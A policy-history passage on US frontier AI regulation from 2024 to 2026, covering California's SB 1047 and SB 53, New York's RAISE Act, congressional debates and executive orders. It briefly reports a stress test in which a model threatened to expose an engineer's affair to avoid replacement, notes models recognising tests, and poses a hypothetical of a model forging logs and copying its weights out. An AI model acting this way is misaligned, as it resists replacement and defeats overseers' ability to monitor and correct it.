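Wiener also told Lofgren that *Terminator*-style risks were "not the focus of this legislation". This made the bill easier to defend but understated its scope, since one of its four critical harms was a model causing mass casualties with little human supervision. His allies in the Assembly were less guarded, and the committee's analysis described the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of possible human extinction.

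Kwon argued against state action, saying that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with weapons of mass destruction and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the country's response. Wiener answered that, apart from its law on TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". Amodei thought that in theory the issue might be one for the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Later events supported Wiener and Amodei. Kwon had cited Biden's executive order as evidence of federal progress, and Trump revoked it five months later. Wiener had warned a meeting of start-up founders that summer that Republicans had promised to repeal it.

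Start-ups also opposed the bill, although few could afford to train a covered model. In a letter circulated by Y Combinator, which Altman once ran, more than 130 founders claimed that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The bill's perjury clause concerned lying to the state about a model, and Wiener removed it in August. Trade associations were still not satisfied, and in a coalition letter of August 23, CCIA (2024) complained that the amendments left most of the bill's central problems in place, above all developers' liability.

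### The votes and the veto

The Senate had first passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly approved the amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener's office announced slightly different totals on the day of each vote, probably because members can add or change votes after the roll call. The bill had reached the third step of the scale in both chambers.

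Newsom then had a month to sign or veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other California Democrats in Congress had already urged him to veto it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, opposed it. On September 9, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that their companies could feasibly test for these risks, though some of those companies had told the legislature the opposite.

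Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for it. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that safety protocols should be compulsory, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He gave three main reasons for rejecting this one:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.
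- It ignored how people used a system. A large model would face strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.
- It did not rest on enough evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing.

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough. The first two reasons do conflict, but a law based on each system's measured danger could in principle satisfy both. The point about size had some merit. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum, so a cheap model with dangerous abilities would have been exempt.

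Newsom's objection about use is weaker against catastrophic misuse. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window, which no regulator would class as a high-risk setting. As for evidence, the bill would have produced some by making developers test their models and publish audit reports. Senator Scott Wiener said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the text.

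Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate met that threshold, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short, and the legislature let the veto stand. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted outside experts to advise on AI safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener drew on the experts' report for a lighter bill, which Newsom signed in 2025.

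## 2025: Congress weighs a ban on state rules while two states legislate

At the start of 2025, no American law imposed safety duties on frontier developers. Newsom had vetoed California's bill, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order requiring developers to report to the government. Sam Altman, who had earlier urged Congress to adopt licensing, returned to the Senate on May 8 and argued against licensing.

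### Altman's second testimony

At the Commerce Committee's hearing, "Winning the AI Race", chairman Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. In 2023 he had listed a licensing agency as his "number one" recommendation, as GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* noted. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw "a notable shift in posture" among several industry leaders. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed with Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels".

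Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, and Altman said no, "some policy is good". But he added that policy could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this as he learned "how the world works". When Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed NIST to set AI standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted the industry to work out the standards first and a government body to adopt them later. When asked about testing that companies do voluntarily, he called outside testing a critical part of OpenAI's process.

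Cruz's question was also loaded. Schatz pointed out that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval, and the EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. Altman complained that a "long process" delayed OpenAI's launches in Europe, but the Act's duties for such models would not take effect for another three months, so other EU rules, such as those on privacy, were a more likely cause. Cruz said California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature had passed it by large majorities before the governor vetoed it.

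Altman's own forecasts make the change harder to explain away. In 2023 he told Senator Hirono that he wanted licensing in place as the industry approached AGI. In his written statement for the new hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said that OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his own account, the time for licensing was close. In it he also wrote that AGI has to be safe and that OpenAI tests its models "relentlessly", but he did not ask for a regulator or a safety law.

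One possible reason is competition. In 2015 Altman argued that American companies were so far ahead that a little regulation would not make them lose their lead. When asked in 2025 how close China was, he said the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". The politics had also changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was mostly representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Both explanations could be true, and Altman could still believe in the danger in either case. In September 2026 he called the government's voluntary review of an unreleased OpenAI model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

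### The ten-year moratorium

Two weeks after the hearing, on May 22, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's tax and spending package, in which House Republicans had included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or systems, except for criminal laws and laws that treat AI like any other technology. When federal law overrides state laws, which is called *preemption*, it normally replaces them with a federal rule, but this proposal did not include one.

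The Senate was considering the package under a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but restricts provisions unrelated to federal money. So Cruz's committee rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition and released its text on June 5, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Under the Senate version, states that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A rich state such as California could have kept its laws and done without the money.

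Dario Amodei objected in The New York Times the same day. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he accepted the motive of avoiding a patchwork of state laws but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". Without a federal plan, he argued, a ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He also described an Anthropic stress test in which a model with access to a man's email found that he planned to replace it and threatened to expose his affair.

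Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard. Developers would have to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies and their plans to reduce risk, and disclose what they had done after the tests to make a model safe. In the meantime, states could pass similarly narrow laws, which the federal standard could later supersede. He was asking for less than in his 2023 testimony, when he called for compulsory tests, though his forecasts remained urgent. He argued that disclosure would let lawmakers decide whether they needed to do more. This makes sense as a first step, but it depends on Congress acting quickly on what it learns.

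Other large companies supported the ban. The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI favored taking AI regulation away from the states, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the measure as the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and others. White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed it, but seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it.

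The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had worked on children's online safety. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium, with exceptions for laws on child safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the wording would lead to many lawsuits over which state laws survived. Cantwell called the deal a "giveaway to tech companies". Blackburn withdrew within a day and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, adding that the states had done so. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* quotes her speech and Cruz's concession that "outside interests" had helped kill the deal.

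The Senate adopted the amendment on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, because even Cruz voted to remove his own provision once the deal had failed. The senators who led the fight talked much more about children, consumers, deepfakes and robocalls than about catastrophe. But the vote mattered for catastrophic risk because New York's legislature had passed a frontier safety bill in June and California's was working on another, and the House version would have made both unenforceable.

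### The December executive order

After declining to ban state rules, Congress did not enact a national standard of its own. On September 29, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill based on part of their 2023 licensing plan. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. The bill did not leave committee that year. Late in the autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption of state rules to the annual defense bill.

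Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11 titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies would not face "50 discordant State ones". The Justice Department was to form a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department was to list burdensome state laws and attach conditions to some federal broadband money, a method similar to one the Senate had rejected.

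A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The federal government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and no federal statute set safety duties for frontier models. The order singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of flawed state regulation, which suggests that frontier safety was not its main target. The order still gave governors a reason to hesitate. Trump signed it eight days before New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's frontier law.

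### The Statement on Superintelligence

While Congress was debating whether states could regulate AI at all, the Future of Life Institute published a much larger demand than its 2023 pause letter. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition should stay in place until two conditions were met:

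- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, former national security adviser Susan Rice and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. The list had several hundred names at its release and passed 100,000 before the end of the year. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had signed the milder extinction statement of 2023, were not on the list when it appeared, and neither were Musk and Zuckerberg.

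The statement improved on the pause letter in one way, by tying the end of the ban to evidence instead of a date. This addressed Altman's objection to a fixed-length pause. Russell argued that the proposal was hardly a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures from companies that themselves saw a chance of human extinction.

The text would be difficult to turn into law because it does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how to measure public consent. A regulator would also need to know in advance whether a training run was likely to produce superintelligence. A legislature could address these problems, for instance with a compute threshold and a designated scientific panel. California and New York, the two states that legislated on frontier models in 2025, did not try to. They required disclosure and let developers decide whether to build more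 capable models.

### California's SB 53

The experts Newsom enlisted after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, published their report in June 2025. It recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessments. Scott Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, around those ideas, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and notes that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

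The bill became milder as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that the Senate first passed it by 37 votes to 0. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date the committee chose to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement. A late analysis by the California Legislature lists other changes, including reducing the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from whistleblower protection. The Senate accepted the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

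The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

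**What counts as catastrophic.** The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must concern a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count. The model must have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
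- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

If a hacker closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid, the attack has human oversight, so it probably falls outside the second item of this definition. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

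A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The framework must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of making a material change.

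The law does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer could write a lax framework, follow it and legally release a dangerous model. A stricter framework carries more legal risk, because developers can be fined for breaking their own rules. That gives companies some reason to promise less, although a weak framework would be public and could embarrass them.

When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must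 keep the full text for five years.

A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A frontier developer may not silence or punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. But this protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

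California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or file a required incident report, makes a prohibited false statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. The Act took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
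|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the cost |
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk was unreasonable | Legal, unless it breaks the developer's own framework |
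| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, to the attorney general | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk |
| Fines | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |

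SB 53 is weaker on nearly every line. The last line is an exception, because a company that skips tests included in its framework can face a fine even if no harm follows. The maximum fine for one violation is small, at about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue and a much smaller percentage for the biggest developers.

SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's counterproposal of July 2024 but omits the liability for weak plans that the company had also wanted. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or agreed to testing with the federal government. The final text allows a narrower version of this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal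 rule is at least as strict.

SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as the bill Newsom had faulted for covering only the largest models. The legislature acknowledged in the Act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may be needed then.

Critics doubted that the state could tell when a company broke the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that without audits, enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the "suspicions of the California Attorney General". The group, which advocates AI safeguards, was arguing against copying SB 53 into a federal law that would override stricter state ones.

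### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explains that the bill would have forbidden these developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The same prohibition was the central rule of SB 1047. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

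Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that technology companies lobbied Governor Hochul to weaken New York's bill, while its sponsors pressed for stronger guardrails. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and Hochul signed this one on that condition on December 19. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators then replaced most of the text with California's, dropping the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as a substantial overhaul.

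The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same computing threshold, $500 million revenue line for large developers and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. It requires the same kind of published framework, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject rather than how it "approaches" it, a small change of wording that could matter in court. Both laws can apply to the same company, since New York's covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state.

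New York is stricter in four other respects:

1. *Faster reports.* A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against 15 days in California. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same.
2. *Higher fines for repeat offenders.* The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
3. *Registration.* A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which names its main owners and contacts, and renewing it every two years. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.
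4. *A dedicated office.* A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will run the system. Large developers will pay its costs, and it can write rules that require further disclosures.

The state registers companies but does not license them, so it cannot turn one away because its model is dangerous. The office's power to make rules may prove more important, because the office can add reporting duties without waiting for the legislature. In California, a state department can only recommend changes to the definitions each year.

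New York's whistleblower protections are weaker than those in SB 53. The RAISE Act text published by the New York State Senate has no section on whistleblowers. The state's general labor law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it does not require AI companies to set up an anonymous channel or send updates on a complaint. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 it had reached the fourth step of the scale, enactment, while SB 53 had reached the fifth, a duty in force.

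### A malfunction discovered on a Monday

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer find that a model the company uses internally for programming has been switching off its activity logs and forging entries to hide the gaps. During those gaps, it copied parts of its weights to an outside server. Nobody was testing it for such behavior, and nobody has been hurt.

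Both laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count. The Monday discovery probably qualifies under the fourth, since a model that hides its actions and copies itself has begun to evade control.

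The company must then file these reports:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | Tuesday, March 16 (15 days) | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4 (72 hours) |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same |
| If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2 | The same |

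New York's deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident has happened or has enough information to reasonably believe one has. If engineers see missing logs on Monday but need until Wednesday to rule out an ordinary software fault, the deadline could move to Saturday. California's 15 days run from when the company discovers the incident, which allows more time to investigate but could leave the state uninformed for two weeks while a copy of the model is outside the company's control. The 24-hour notice would apply if, for example, the copy had gained control of equipment at a chemical plant. That notice could go to the police or a public safety agency, and neither text clearly excuses the company from also filing the ordinary report.

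If the model had copied its weights without deceiving anyone, and no one was hurt, the developer might not have to report it to either state. The Hugging Face breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 might not have been reportable either. California's law was in force by then, but an intrusion that injured nobody would probably not have been a critical safety incident unless the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes.

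A smaller developer with a frontier model would have the same reporting deadlines in both states, but the fines for missing them apply only to large developers.

### Enforcement and other states

California's attorney general is not known to have sought a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, so the law had not reached the sixth step. The most specific public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against a model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous, which matters because SB 53 holds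 companies to the frameworks they write themselves.

Outsiders cannot count the incidents that developers have reported, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous totals each year starting January 1, 2027. New York's first such report is due a year later.

Legislators in other states also proposed laws on frontier AI. Bills introduced in Illinois and Michigan in 2025 would have required yearly outside audits, a requirement that California dropped. In early 2026, a Republican legislator in Utah proposed requiring large developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. The White House told Utah's lawmakers in February that it was categorically opposed to the bill, which then stalled in the Republican-controlled legislature.

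## January to August 2026: the warnings become requests for binding rules

At the start of 2026, the White House was still opposing state AI laws and Dario Amodei was asking mainly for disclosure. Anthropic then built a model whose hacking ability alarmed the Trump administration too. By June, Amodei wanted the government to have the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Amodei's January essay

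Amodei published an essay of about 20,000 words on January 26. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared around 2027 and could think ten times as fast as everyone else. He thought AI on that level could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. He then listed what a national security adviser ought to worry about:

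1. *Autonomy.* The AI systems might have hostile aims of their own and overpower humanity.
2. *Misuse for destruction.* Terrorists or lone killers could use them to do far more damage than they could alone.
3. *Misuse for seizing power.* A dictator or a company could use them to dominate everyone else.
4. *Economic disruption.* Even peaceful systems could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
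5. *Indirect effects.* A flood of new technology could destabilize societies.

Amodei wrote that people should probably worry much more about the third danger than the second, so the numbering is not a ranking. Among the destructive uses, he feared biology by far the most.

He took a middle position on autonomy. He argued that training is unpredictable, that some of the strange behavior it produces will be persistent and destructive, and that such behavior becomes more dangerous as models improve. He rejected the claim that training inevitably produces a hunger for power, which he thought rested on hidden assumptions. He also rejected the idea that AI systems will simply do as they are told, because models had already deceived people and attempted blackmail in experiments. Tests before release might miss dangerous behavior. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize when it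 was being tested, and that a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it treat a test as real.

The section on biology updates his 2023 testimony. Few people with the skill to release a plague want to, and Amodei feared that AI would give that skill to people who do. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process. He thought the best objection was one he had rarely heard, that people disturbed enough to want such an attack may lack the patience for months of work, but he called this "very flimsy protection".

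Amodei concluded that voluntary measures would not last. The filters that block answers about biological weapons accounted for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some Claude models, and a competitor could save that money by leaving them out. But he was wary of strict laws, because they impose costs on companies that doubt the danger, and "there is some chance they are right". He thought detailed rules written too early could also require useless tests and discredit safety legislation. He therefore wanted to start with transparency laws like those in California and New York, then use the evidence they produced to write stricter, narrower rules. He thought the time for such rules on biological weapons might be near.

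Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. But the legal remedies were modest compared with the compulsory tests Amodei had asked the Senate for in 2023, although he wrote that the world was now "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been that year.

### Claude Mythos Preview

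In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. The company gave it to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

The announcement changed attitudes in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the administration had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. After Mythos, senior officials talked about balancing innovation with safety and even considered requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the model's abilities had persuaded her to back a federal AI bill.

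Mythos changed minds in a way a decade of essays had not, perhaps because it was a product officials could assess rather than a forecast. It also did not closely match the earlier warnings. In January, Amodei had mentioned cyberattacks only briefly, because they were much less likely than biological attacks to kill people and defenders had some hope of keeping up.

### The executive order of June 2

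Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on May 21 but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). One dispute was over how long the government could examine a model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

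The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
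3. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The order's 30-day period is counted back from a model's release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. But press reports, such as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), described the review as taking place before the model's public release.

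A developer can decline to take part at any stage, and the order gives officials no power to refuse a release. One clause rules out using the section on frontier models to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify for review. Biden's order also covered biological weapons and loss of control, and it required companies to report the results of their own tests, but under Trump's order officials would examine the model itself.

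The order was still a clear change of direction. In January 2025 Trump had described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation, and in December he had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In the order's opening section he acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", although he also boasted there of refusing to burden the industry with regulation.

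The administration soon went much further than its own order. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, according to Bullock, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether. Bullock notes that people disagreed about how serious the vulnerability behind the decision was. He calls the result "a de facto licensing regime", imposed abruptly and without due process for the company, under powers not designed for AI.

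The voluntary framework was due on August 1. Officials showed it to companies that month, and by September the government was reviewing an unreleased OpenAI model with the company's agreement.

### Amodei asks for a power to block releases

Amodei had published his second essay of the year on June 10, between the release of Fable 5 and the export order. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) summed up its main request in the headline. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed to treat frontier models like airplanes, whose makers need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic released a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised "substantial financial backing" for it. The proposal had five parts:

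- Every model above a compute threshold would undergo tests by a qualified outside body in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block a model's release if those tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas. The law would need protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.
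- The testers could work for a government agency, or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.
- Developers would have to guard their model weights well and regularly test their own defenses.
- They would have to report safety incidents promptly.

Amodei gave two reasons for not having asked for this earlier. The first was that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the worst ones. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where rules that mattered little could end up taking 95 percent of the effort. The second reason was political. When most people saw AI as another consumer app, transparency laws "felt like all that was possible". In his view, Mythos had removed both obstacles by making the power and the danger of AI "undeniable".

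This is consistent with the January essay, in which he wrote that strong evidence would justify strong rules. But it leaves out his Senate testimony of July 2023, when he proposed mandatory tests before release and accepted that they might slow the industry. In June 2026 he largely returned to that position, and his request now explicitly included the power to block a release.

The new evidence also covered less than the proposal did. Mythos showed that a model could be dangerous in one of the four areas, but Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind. Testing for loss of control is difficult because, as he had described in January, a model that can tell when it is being tested may pass and then behave differently. Outside testers would be less likely than a company to overlook a bad result, but their independence would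 not solve this problem.

He added that tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, but he did not yet want legislation for that. By September he and other company heads were calling for a slower pace.

### The other company heads

Amodei was pleased to see his peers "come around to the same positions", but no other prominent company head had published a legal proposal as detailed as his. In February, Sam Altman told an international AI summit in New Delhi that the world urgently needed safeguards and might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate countries' efforts. His position differed sharply from his 2025 Senate testimony, though Congress alone could not grant this request. At the same summit, Demis Hassabis told the BBC that he wanted "smart regulation" aimed at the real risks.

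Elon Musk continued to speak of existential danger, but his company, xAI, did little more than the law required. Bullock described the safety framework that xAI published under California's SB 53 as "barebones" and much vaguer than its competitors'. He thought the state had no realistic way to demand a better one.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam also backed it. Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft was meant to gather comments before a formal introduction, so it had not yet reached the second step of the scale. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state rules and had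 looked for a Democratic partner for months.

The draft ran to 269 pages and covered schools, jobs and research as well as safety. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework much like the one SB 53 requires, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have gone beyond SB 53 by making CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, a separate agency with $100 million a year and having it license "independent verification organizations" to audit whether developers were adequately reducing catastrophic risks.

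Bullock thought this was the best federal framework proposed so far, mainly because it let the Commerce Department write detailed rules. Illinois legislators had passed a frontier safety bill in May that required outside audits, but the developer would choose and pay the auditor, and the bill gave the state no power to set further standards. Bullock expected auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could set minimum standards and revoke an auditor's license. It could also require developers' frameworks to be of decent quality, which would deal with cases like xAI's.

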